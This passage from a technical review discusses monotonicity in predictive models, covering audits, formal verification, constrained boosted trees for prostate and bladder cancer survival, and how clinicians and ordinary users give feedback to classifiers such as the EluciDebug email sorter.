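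A developer debugging their own model has no reason to do this, but a company that must satisfy a regulator might. According to Xin and colleagues, under guidance for US state insurance regulators, insurers should provide plots of each feature's effect when they use tree-based models to set prices. An auditor who sees only the plots and the data would have trouble noticing the trick.

Plotting every individual curve helps expose the altered models, because their curves jump visibly where a person's record stops being realistic. Showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves mostly hides these jumps. Xin and colleagues warn that a more carefully designed alteration might make the jumps less obvious. A search limited to realistic inputs should be harder to fool, since the altered model still makes its original predictions on those inputs.

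Rejected applicants usually have less evidence than auditors. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) considers people who receive an explanation from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one case. If the explanation gives income a negative weight, the applicant can conclude that the model is inaccurate somewhere, but this finding doesn't give them grounds to contest the decision. An individual curve would be more direct evidence because it comes from the model itself.

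### No violation found and no violation possible

A single violating pair proves that a model isn't monotonic, and anyone can check it by running the model twice. But a search that finds no violations doesn't prove that the model is monotonic. For seven of Sharma and Wehrheim's 90 models, the search stopped because the solver proved that the first stand-in tree was monotonic, though the real model could still have had violations.

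Random tests can at least limit how common violations are. If a model breaks a rule on a share $v$ of all possible inputs, the chance that $N$ independent random inputs all miss it is $(1-v)^N$. After 2,000 tests without a violation, one can be 95% confident that

$$v\le 1-0.05^{1/2000}\approx 0.0015,$$

or 0.15%. Alif and Afrin used bounds of this kind for the networks they had trained with penalties and a search for violations. The bound was at most 0.19% for every network.

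A more thorough search of a sample of these networks then found violations of 63% of the rules it checked, compared with 78% for ordinary networks. Training had made violations much rarer but had seldom removed them altogether, and those that remained weren't trivial in size.

Violations can also be more common among real people than among possible inputs. After the same training on data about reoffending, violations remained on less than 0.05% of possible inputs but for 1.3% of the real defendants in the test set. Real cases cluster in a small part of the input range, and the remaining violations may cluster there too.

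Ruling out violations completely requires a proof that covers every input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this problem is co-NP-complete for neural networks, which means that no known method is always fast and the time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that it is exactly as hard as proving that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. Researchers have spent years developing solvers for that problem, and those solvers can be used here too.

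In practice, the solvers are still limited. Alif and Afrin's exact method failed to finish within 90 seconds per rule even on very small networks, and a second method couldn't prove any rule for any unconstrained network. They could certify only networks that were monotonic by construction. With more time or better solvers, some of the unconstrained networks might pass.

A more limited proof is often possible. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes a check on a neural network that detects wildfires from images. For each pair of a background and a fire, a solver checks whether the network's output behaves monotonically as the fire gets more intense, over a whole range of intensities. A lender could do the same for one applicant over every income between two limits. This would be stronger evidence than a plot, which shows only the calculated points, but the result wouldn't apply to other applicants.

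Proofs are easier for models built from decision trees. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) studies models that predict where an earthquake will shift the ground sideways. Predicted risk should rise with the strength of the shaking, but in an unconstrained model of 100 trees, a solver found a site where stronger shaking lowered the predicted risk.

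Kumar retrained the model with monotonic constraints and then proved that no such site remained. The model adds up the outputs of its trees, so if no tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, the total can't fall either. Checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds, while a direct proof for the whole model took 480 seconds. The tree-by-tree check can't prove that the model has a violation, though, because if one tree's output falls by 0.1 where another's rises by 0.3, the total still rises.

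The constraints lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%, a much larger drop than in Alif and Afrin's experiments. The proof also covers only one rule, within the range of values that Kumar specified. The constrained model still broke another rule, that it should never predict a shift where the groundwater is more than five metres deep. A monotonic constraint fixes the direction in which risk changes with depth, but it doesn't force the risk below any particular level.

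## Prostate cancer survival models retrained with monotonic constraints

Monotonic constraints lowered the accuracy of Kumar's earthquake model by 13 percentage points, but they don't always reduce performance. The prostate cancer model in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, by Jacqueline Vallon and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.77 both with and without constraints. The team also asked clinicians which directions to enforce, and tested whether clinicians prefer the constrained model.

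The data come from the National Cancer Database, a US registry, and cover 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 who had surgery to remove the prostate or radiation therapy. The model uses 23 features, including the type of treatment, to predict whether a patient will be alive ten years later. About 75% of the patients were. Vallon and colleagues left out patients who were last known to be alive less than ten years after treatment, but kept everyone who died in that time, which probably makes survival look worse than it was. They accepted some selection bias because they wanted to study errors in the model's behaviour and did not plan to put it into use.

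The curves for tumour stage, prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and the secondary Gleason pattern go up and down instead of falling. PSA is a protein that prostate tumours often release into the blood, and the secondary Gleason pattern grades how abnormal the second most common pattern of cancer cells looks. Some of the errors occur at values that many patients have, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause. The stage curve from a neural network for the same task also changed direction, but it had a very different shape.

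### Asking experts for the expected directions

To decide which curves were wrong, the team asked five clinicians in a survey how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The team selected the features for which most of the clinicians agreed on the direction, then discussed them with a senior clinician on the project. Nine features remained, and an increase in any of them should lower the chance of survival: age, other illnesses, PSA, the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, and four measures of how far the cancer has spread.

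One of those four, the overall stage group, summarizes the other three. The survey question describes a rise in stage group while the other three stay the same, which doesn't normally happen. The clinicians presumably answered for patients in general, so their answers have the same ambiguity as FICO's rule about recent accounts.

Vallon and colleagues considered taking the directions from published research, but thought this would be slow and would miss knowledge that clinicians have never written down. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took seven directions from European risk tables and guidelines for a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will come back. Anyone can check such sources, but they can be out of date. The risk tables predate a now common treatment, and they sometimes rank recent patients by risk barely better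 than chance.

Abbas and colleagues also removed summary features that repeat the tumour stage, because they could make predictions non-monotonic in stage even with a constraint on stage itself. The prostate model keeps its stage group, but constraining that feature prevents the same problem.

### How boosted trees enforce a constraint

The prostate model uses XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, until they reach a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the user only has to mark each feature with 1 for a rising constraint, −1 for a falling one or 0 for none. As with Kumar's model, the total is monotonic if every tree is, so the program can enforce the constraints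 one tree at a time.

Suppose a tree's first split separates patients with stage T1 or T2 from those with stage T3 or T4, and each group gets a number, with higher numbers meaning better predicted survival. If the best numbers are 0.1 for the lower stages and 0.3 for the higher ones, the program rejects the split because predicted survival would rise with stage. It accepts the split if the numbers are 0.4 and −0.2.

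Later splits could still undo this order. Suppose the next split divides the lower-stage patients by treatment, and the best number for those who had external radiation is −0.5. Their predicted survival would then improve if their stage went from T2 to T3, where the number is −0.2. To prevent this, the program sets a bound on each side of the first split, commonly the midpoint of the two original numbers, which is 0.1 here. Later leaves must be at least 0.1 on the lower-stage side and at most 0.1 on the higher-stage side. The lower-stage patients who had external radiation therefore get 0.1 instead of −0.5.

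The midpoint is safe but stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example where the output must rise from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so the midpoint caps everything on the left at 0.45. A second split then divides the right side into 0.5 at the top and 0.8 at the bottom. A group of points at the bottom left has a true value of 0.7. Predicting 0.7 there would satisfy the constraint, since the bottom right is 0.8, but the cap holds the prediction at 0.45.

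Auguste and colleagues wrote a slower method that computes the exact bound for each part of the tree and gives these points their true value. They also discourage splits on constrained features near the top of a tree, where the bounds affect the most leaves. On census data, their best method reduced the model's error by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% when the model performed best. With hundreds of trees, later trees can make up for much of what the bounds prevent in earlier ones.

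Sometimes the constraints rule out every candidate split, and the tree stops growing. The XGBoost documentation recommends trying more cut-off points for each feature. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has had a gentler rule for trees that predict several outcomes at once. If two leaves are in the wrong order, both get the same value, much as isotonic regression pools neighbouring values.

Monotonic constraints apply only to known values. About 30% of the prostate patients have no recorded tumour stage, and XGBoost learns from the data which side of each split to send them to. A missing stage therefore has no fixed place in the order of stages, so a constrained model can still learn from gaps in the records, as the diabetes model did.

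### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Constraints might help most when data are scarce, because chance patterns are then most misleading. To test this, Vallon and colleagues trained models with and without constraints on between 100 and 8,000 patients, using 300 random samples at each size. The constrained models had a higher AUC with 100 or 200 patients, but there was no visible difference with 300 or more.

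The two kinds of model still made different predictions. One of the team's measures is the average gap between the two predicted probabilities of survival,

$$d_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big|p_i^{A}-p_i^{B}\big|,$$

where $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ are the two models' predictions for patient $i$ and $q$ is the number of test patients. The others are the share of patient pairs that the models rank differently and the total difference between their SHAP values. All three shrink as the training data grow, but then level off above zero.

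The team concludes that models with the same test performance can behave differently, and that expert knowledge can guide the choice between them without lowering that performance. D'Amour and colleagues expect this of an underspecified problem. However, an AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so equal AUCs don't show that the predicted probabilities are equally accurate. The test patients also come from the same registry and years as the training patients, so nobody knows which model would do better elsewhere.

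To check that constraints can hurt performance, the team reversed all nine, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other constrained variables. The AUC was clearly lower at every training size. Vallon and colleagues take this to mean that constraints are harmless only when the knowledge behind them is reliable.

That conclusion is too strong, because reversing a feature's constraint has mostly the same effect as removing the feature. If survival falls with age in the data but the constraint only allows it to rise, the best curve the model can fit is flat. Losing age alone, out of the nine features, would make predictions of ten-year survival much worse. The test therefore shows that at least one of the nine directions is right, but not that all of them are.

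A constraint can contradict the data without lowering the AUC, as happened with the bladder cancer data. Abbas and colleagues used records of 435 patients from a UK trial. The cancer came back in 45% of patients with the earliest stage, Ta, but in only 28% of those with the next stage, T1. An unconstrained XGBoost model learned this reversed pattern. When the researchers raised each patient's stage by one and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell in 74% of cases. For carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat form of the cancer, it fell in 90%.

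Constraints on seven features removed every monotonicity violation, and the AUC went from 0.718 to 0.723, a difference well within chance. But the constrained model almost stopped using stage, which became the 17th most important of 18 features, rather than learning that a higher stage is dangerous. It compensated with other features. An unchanged AUC is therefore weak evidence that an enforced direction is correct.

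In this case the direction may even be wrong. Abbas and colleagues think patients with more advanced cancers got more intensive treatment, as in the asthma example, but they had no data to test this. They also cite research on patients who receive long-term BCG, an immunotherapy for bladder cancer. In these patients, stage and grade predict progression and death, while recurrence depends on other factors, such as the number of tumours. A doctor who expects every bad outcome to become more likely with stage could be wrong about recurrence.

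The constraint is easier to defend for the number of tumours. The trial data agree with the guidelines, yet the unconstrained model predicted a lower risk in 20% of cases when the number went up. These errors are probably noise. By one standard calculation, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, more than three times as many as the trial provided.

Noise should matter less with tens of thousands of patients, but the prostate model still has dips. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, offer one explanation. They write each recorded outcome as

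$$y = g(x) + h(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the relationship that experts expect, $h$ is a systematic error in the records and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. More data average out the noise but not the systematic error. For a simplified kind of neural network, they prove that a small network can be too simple to learn $h$, whereas a large one learns $g$ and $h$ together however much data it gets. In a simulation where the error affected only some of the cases, a network with 5 hidden units gave a rising curve, and one with 5,000 units did not.

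If underspecification alone caused the dips in the prostate model, the dips should move when the team trains the model on different samples of patients. Dips that recur at the same stage would point to a pattern in the data, whether from errors, treatment or how patients were selected. Vallon and colleagues trained hundreds of models on different samples, so they could have checked whether the dips move, but they report how much the models differ without saying where the dips occur, and they leave the cause open.

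### Penalties instead of constraints

A neural network has no splits to reject, so developers often add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a risk that should rise with its inputs, a typical form is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ f(x)-f(x')+\varepsilon\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $x'$ is a copy of case $x$ with one or more inputs raised, $\varepsilon$ is now a small safety margin, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If a higher stage lowers a patient's predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.26, the pair $(x, x')$ adds about 0.04 to the average inside the brackets. The dip remains after training if it fits the training data well enough to outweigh the penalty.

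*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Yew Lee Tan, 2026) compared training penalties and built-in guarantees on simulated financial histories, such as how much of a credit limit a borrower uses over time. Networks trained with penalties still had violations, as Alif and Afrin's did, while networks that were monotonic by construction had none. The violations that remain after a penalty depend on the input, so they are hard to audit.

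A simple way to guarantee monotonic predictions is to allow only weights of zero or more and units whose output never falls as their input rises. Raising an input can then never lower the prediction. The guarantee also holds under dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction to estimate its uncertainty, because each reduced network still has no negative weights. Penalizing non-monotonic predictions in the full network doesn't ensure that the reduced networks are monotonic.

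Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use a network made of adjustable curves. A list of numbers controls each curve's height, and the curve rises if each number is larger than the one before. Training therefore adjusts the steps between them:

$$\gamma_k=\omega_1+\sum_{t=2}^{k} e^{\omega_t}.$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the $k$th number in the list, and training can give the $\omega$ values any size or sign. Since $e^{\omega}$ is always positive, the numbers in the list always increase. The network's accuracy was 65.49% on loan defaults, compared with 65.47% for the best competing model, and 89.6% on heart disease, compared with 91.3%. The competing models were also monotonic, so these figures don't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

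A built-in guarantee can also rule out some monotonic curves, as the midpoint bound in trees does. Tan points out that if a network with non-negative weights uses ReLU units, its curves can only get steeper or stay straight, so it can't learn a monotonic risk that rises quickly and then levels off. Other types of unit solve this problem. Software can also fail to enforce the monotonicity it is supposed to guarantee, as Sharma and Wehrheim found with LightGBM.

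Some penalties don't encode the expected direction. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, fit a straight line to the network's own predictions for a feature. They then sort the cases by prediction and penalise each step where the prediction rises by less than the line does. They report better accuracy for several kinds of network, on data that include ride-hailing trips in Chicago.

But the line's slope comes from the network. If the network has the direction backwards, the line slopes backwards too. Reversing the feature changes the sign of both the slope and every step along the line, so their product and the penalty stay the same. By this formula, the method can reduce scatter around a trend, but it does not push the network to correct a reversed trend. It also penalises a correct curve that rises steeply and then levels off, because the flat part rises more slowly than the line.

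### Correcting a finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, so Overman and colleagues correct a finished model's output by turning each prediction into a range. Suppose a model predicts survival of 0.70 at one stage and 0.74 at the next, where it should be no higher. Widening both predictions by 0.02 in each direction gives ranges of 0.68 to 0.72 and 0.72 to 0.76. Both ranges include 0.72, so they are compatible with the rule that survival should not rise from one stage to the next.

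The method chooses the width using cases held out from training. For each case, it changes the one feature to a value drawn from the data and checks whether the two ranges are entirely in the wrong order. It then picks the narrowest ranges for which, on average, no more than a chosen share of these checks will fail on new cases. This approach, called conformal risk control, works for any model.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets. They also converted the ranges back into single predictions, adjusted to follow the expected trend. If the prediction should fall as a feature rises, for example, they added a little at low values of the feature and subtracted a little at high ones. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions.

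| Prediction and rule | Original model | Corrected, 10% of checks may fail | Corrected, 1% may fail | Constrained in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output, falls with exhaust vacuum | 10.19 | 10.47 | 14.46 | 16.21 |
| Abalone age, rises with shell weight | 5.41 | 5.46 | 6.67 | 5.45 |
| Concrete strength, rises with cement | 24.15 | 24.18 | 25.45 | 22.44 |

On the power plant data, correction reduces accuracy less than a constraint does. The original model failed 75% of the checks on this data, so the rule conflicts with much of what the model had learned. (A check can cover several pairs of inputs, so the share of pairs in the wrong order may not be 75%.) On the other two datasets, the constraint is better for anyone who wants few violations. The constrained models were also trained on the cases that the correction method sets aside, which may have improved their results.

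The formal guarantee is fairly weak. If 5% of checks may fail, the proof allows up to a 20% chance that every monotonic curve falls outside the ranges for more than half of the cases. The guarantee also covers only the ranges, so the single predictions can still contain dips. A doctor who wants the guarantee would have to accept a range without a best estimate.

### Six clinicians and 216 pairs of charts

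Constraints require someone to state the rules in advance. Language model developers often rely on feedback instead. People choose the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians could guide a survival model this way. This is harder because a survival model returns only a probability, and a clinician can't tell from "72%" whether the model uses tumour stage sensibly.

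The team therefore ran a randomised experiment with SHAP charts. Six clinicians each saw two charts for each of 36 patients, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model. Each chart had bars showing the direction and size of the effects of the five features that mattered most to the prediction. The order of the two charts was random, and the clinicians didn't know how the models differed. Beforehand, they watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions to show that they could read the charts.

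The researchers chose conditions in which the charts would differ a lot. They trained the models on only 400 patients, a sample size at which the models are about equally accurate but behave differently. They used nine pairs of models from the quarter of pairs with the largest SHAP differences, and half of the patients came from the quarter whose charts differed most.

The clinicians chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, with a 95% interval of 41.2% to 54.2%). Choosing at random would give about 50%. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 2.62 when they chose the constrained model and 2.65 when they chose the other.

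Vallon and colleagues instead emphasise that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model for patients whose two charts differed more. In a logistic regression, the coefficient was 0.29 (p = 0.031), so each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing that model by about 1.34. One more unit would raise a probability of 47.7% to about 55%. The team calls this first evidence that clinicians can provide the feedback needed to align such models.

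The trend is hard to reconcile with that reading. If clinicians recognised the better model when the charts were very different and guessed when they were similar, they would have chosen it more than half the time overall. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, so the rising trend means that they tended to choose the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. This may have been chance, or they may have liked something else about those charts. Either way, training a system on all 216 choices would not teach it to favour the constrained model.

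The trend is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.03 to 0.56, and the regression adjusts for the pair of models but not for the clinician. With only six clinicians, one person's habits could affect the result a lot. Each patient was assigned to a single clinician, so nobody can tell how often two clinicians would have agreed.

The charts may be more to blame than the clinicians, because SHAP values for a single patient can't show a violation. In an example from Abbas and colleagues, a patient had a low-stage, high-grade tumour. The unconstrained model subtracted 0.6 percentage points for the high grade and added 0.5 for the low stage, both against medical expectation. The constrained model added 0.2 for the grade and subtracted 0.3 for the stage. The predicted risks were 27.0% and 28.7%, and a chart limited to the five largest bars could easily leave out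 both features.

Abbas and colleagues write that SHAP did not reveal the reversal in their model, but this is true only of charts that rank features by importance. Across patients, the correlation between tumour stage and its SHAP value was −0.85 without constraints and +0.88 with them, so a plot of SHAP value against stage would have clearly shown the wrong direction. A better experiment would show clinicians how each model's predictions change with stage or PSA. The survey asked about direction, and five clinicians' answers were enough to produce nine constraints.

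## Text classifiers corrected by their users

People who use a text classifier, such as the part of an email program that sorts messages into folders, can often correct the model themselves, whereas the clinicians who compared survival charts could only prefer one model to the other. A text classifier's features are words, and most people can tell whether a word is related to a topic. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method called explanatory debugging, in which the program explains a prediction and the user corrects the model by changing that explanation.

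In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to a sports folder if they mention hockey and to a project folder if they concern work. She could sort Bob's messages by hand until the program learns the pattern, but that may take until after the hockey season ends. Moving a message is also ambiguous, because the program might learn that everything from Bob belongs in the sports folder. If Alice can see which words the program uses, she can add "hockey" to them.

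Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be truthful and complete, but short enough to read. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself, see even the small effects of those corrections, and undo them. The program should never ignore a correction.

### The EluciDebug prototype

EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, in this case hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For a message $d$ and a folder $c$,

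$$\Pr(c\mid d)\ \propto\ \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n\mid c)^{f_n}.$$

$\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the messages that the user has already sorted, and $f_n$ is the number of times word $w_n$ occurs in the new message. The program estimates the probability of each word from

$$\Pr(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}},$$

where $F_{nc}$ counts how often the word occurs in the folder's sorted messages. The number $p_{nc}$ is normally 1. Without it, a word that had never occurred in the hockey folder would have a probability of zero there, and any message containing it could never count as hockey.

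Each extra occurrence of a word multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the prediction can't fall and then rise again as the glucose curve did. The errors a user can correct are words that point to the wrong folder or have too much or too little weight.

When the user selects a message, a panel explains its predicted folder. A word cloud shows the message's known words, with each word's colour showing which folder it favours and its size showing how strongly. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the number of messages in the two folders, and the panel then combines the two parts into the program's confidence.

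A second panel lists every word the classifier uses, each with one bar per folder. The list starts with only the ten words that best separate the two folders in the sorted messages. The user can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. While the user types a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, which helps the user avoid words that would hardly matter. After each change, arrows mark every number that has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed.

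### How a correction enters the formula

Dragging a bar upwards raises $p_{nc}$, as if the word had occurred in that folder more often than it really has. Take an invented classifier that knows three words and has equally many messages in each folder:

| Word | Times in hockey | Times in baseball | Hockey probability | Baseball probability | Hockey probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
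| ice | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 47% |
| player | 3 | 4 | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| season | 3 | 2 | 40% | 30% | 27% |

A new message contains "ice" and "player" once each. Its score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for hockey and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for baseball, so the program chooses baseball with 56% confidence. The word cloud would show that "ice" is equally likely in both folders, perhaps because somebody wrote about putting ice on a pitcher's shoulder. The user drags the hockey bar for "ice" upwards until $p$ rises from 1 to 6. The hockey probability of "ice" rises to (6 + 1)/(8 + 7), or 47%, while that of "player" falls from 0.4 to 0.27. The hockey score becomes 0.47 × 0.27 = 0.124, and the message moves to hockey with 55% confidence.

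Raising the probability of "ice" also lowers those of the other two words, because the hockey probabilities must add up to 100%. A message whose only known word is "season" drops from a 57% to a 47% chance of being about hockey and moves to baseball. EluciDebug marks every message that changes folder, which helps because a user watching only the first message would otherwise miss this move.

New labels could also weaken a correction. If the user sorted more messages and all the hockey counts doubled, "ice" would fall from 47% to 36% with $p$ fixed at 6. EluciDebug prevents this by raising the $p$ values in proportion to the counts, but this also keeps mistaken corrections from weakening.

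### Thirty minutes with hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full prototype. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word lists that let them correct the classifier only by labelling messages (putting them in the right folder). Both groups started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones from old online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

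The researchers measured performance by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of messages assigned to a topic that really belong to it) with recall (the share of the topic's messages that the classifier assigns to it).

| | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words in the program's list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words from the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
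| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

On average, users of the full version also added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. Each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much as an action in the other group. But their actions took longer, so they made about 108 in the half hour, compared with 182 in the other group.

The advantage in F1 depends on a limit the researchers imposed. The labels-only group's classifiers always used ten words, while people with the full version could extend their list and ended up with about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt both groups' classifiers to use every word in the labelled messages, as text classifiers often do, the labels-only group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Someone who can easily label 180 messages would therefore do better to label them and use all the words.

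The full version is more useful when labels are scarce, as they are for Alice, who has few messages from Bob and wants a result soon. After the same number of actions, the labels-only group never had the better classifier, whichever set of words it used.

To test understanding, the researchers gave participants three short messages about swimming and tennis and asked how a classifier trained on them would sort twelve others, and why. They graded only the reasons. The groups scored about the same on obvious words, but on words unrelated to the topic, users of the full version scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others scored 2.8. Users of the full version could see a chart of the classifier's words during the test, so the difference partly reflects their ability to read the chart. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, although the full version had displayed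 this effect for every message.

People who understood the classifier better also tended to build better ones, but the correlation was only 0.28. That figure covers both groups together, so the full version could have produced it by raising both understanding and classifier quality, even if understanding didn't improve the classifiers.

### Explanation or richer feedback

Unlike the other version, the full version of EluciDebug showed users explanations and let them change words as well as labels. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied these two differences separately in *No Explainability without Accountability*, again using a naive Bayes classifier and the same kind of hockey and baseball messages.

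Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third could not give feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the predicted topic, and a third named three words that the classifier should use and the topic they indicate. The researchers ran this experiment twice, with 180 people each time. The first classifier was trained on 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, and the second was trained on 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

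The classifiers didn't change during the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers applied each person's feedback and measured accuracy again:

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After label feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After word feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Seeing an explanation changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. The improvement came from the feedback, and feedback on words helped slightly more than labels. This suggests that the richer feedback also accounts for much of EluciDebug's advantage when there are few labels.

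Explanations did influence which words people chose. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words suggested by people who saw explanations were among the model's own top three, compared with 21% for people who saw none. With the stronger classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. People can suggest "goalie" as a good word for hockey without knowing how a classifier works, but they need that knowledge to remove a misleading word or reduce its weight. Explanations could still matter for those corrections, which Smith-Renner and colleagues didn't offer.

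The comparison between words and labels isn't quite fair either, because naming three words and a topic takes more effort than confirming a label, and the researchers don't compare the time each takes. Their rule for applying the words was also somewhat arbitrary. It raised each word's weight by 20% for the chosen topic and lowered it by 20% for the other.

### Removing words that work

EluciDebug's users removed an average of 7.4 of the ten words the program had chosen for them. The program had probably picked some of these by chance, because its training set had only ten messages. Kulesza and colleagues don't report how much the removals helped, and a word that looks irrelevant can be a good predictor.

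Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) examine such words in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* They trained classifiers on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories and looked for words that predict the rating well but seem to suggest the opposite rating. "Problems" is a sign of a positive review. In reviews of car products, "fit" is a sign of a negative one, because customers expect a part to fit and mostly mention it when it doesn't. These patterns also hold in reviews outside the training data, so a user who "corrected" them in a tool like EluciDebug would make the predictions worse.

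In an experiment with 300 people, a chart showing how many positive and negative reviews contained a word was enough for participants to judge the direction of the word's effect correctly. But they didn't find the chart alone helpful or trustworthy, and they needed examples or common phrases to understand why the word had that effect. EluciDebug's bars are much like this chart. Its users could open messages containing a word to see how people use it, but they started with only ten labelled messages, so they had little evidence for judging whether a surprising pattern was real or a coincidence.

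### Frustration, trust and the wish to correct

Smith-Renner and colleagues expected explanations to frustrate people who could see errors but not fix them. With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. Seeing explanations without being able to give feedback was therefore the worst combination. But explanations didn't increase frustration measurably more for people who couldn't give feedback than for those who could. Participants' comments suggest they were annoyed mainly because the highlighted words showed how poor the classifier was.

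The highlighting method may have made the classifier look worse than it was. It picked the words whose probabilities differed most between the two topics, regardless of which topic they favoured, so it could highlight a baseball word as a reason for assigning an email to hockey.

With the stronger classifier, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration. Average frustration, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 2.6 with the stronger classifier and 3.9 with the weaker one. Asking people to suggest words without showing them an explanation reduced their trust, compared with neither asking for suggestions nor showing an explanation.

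Participants wanted to be able to correct the classifier whatever its quality. They rated the importance of giving feedback at 6.4 for the weaker classifier and 6.3 for the stronger one. Explanations did not affect these ratings, but the ratings were so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. The question was hypothetical, and people may be less willing to correct a real email program every day.

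Many participants also expected the classifier to improve by itself. Of those who had given the weaker classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong earlier.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found the same optimism in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They showed people passages from history and computer science textbooks, along with a naive Bayes classifier's prediction and its five most influential words. They had reversed the effect of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence for history. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the predictions and rated the words, and a third also edited the word list. The last two groups believed that the classifier updated after each round, but its accuracy stayed at 80%.

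The type of feedback did not significantly affect trust or how accurate people thought the classifier was, among either 144 crowd workers or 94 students. By contrast, Smith-Renner and colleagues found a gain in trust with their weaker classifier. In both text experiments, people in all three groups thought the classifier had become more accurate by the last round. When Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to mark faces in images, perceived accuracy instead fell over time, and more detailed corrections reduced trust.

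Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a missed face is clearly an error. But the two tasks differed in other ways too. Everyone in the text experiments saw the influential words, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of explanations. The results do show that users can sincerely report an improvement that hasn't happened. A program that accepts corrections should therefore measure its accuracy on messages with known labels and show the user the result.

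### Where this kind of debugging has helped

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people corrected language-processing models after seeing explanations. The clearest successes involve models that rely on accidental features of their training data. In a 2016 experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers saw LIME explanations for ten predictions and marked words that shouldn't matter. The researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the model performed better on other data after every round.

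FIND, a tool that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed with Lucia Specia, applies the same idea to neural networks. People view word clouds that represent the patterns a network has learned, and reject the irrelevant patterns. The tool then disables those patterns and retrains the network. It worked well against gender bias in a model that detects abusive language. It helped less when a model trained on reviews of one type of product had to classify reviews of another, because that fault was harder to see in the word clouds.

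The evidence is thin. All 15 studies used English text, and five used the same collection of discussion-group messages that supplied the hockey and baseball examples. Many of that collection's faults are easy to remove without explanations, for instance by deleting punctuation and names before training. Four studies simulated the feedback and involved no people. Only two tested language models that had learned from large amounts of text before training for the task, although such models were already standard by then. No study compared ways of explaining a model and applying corrections across different tasks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had seen no wide use of such methods outside research.

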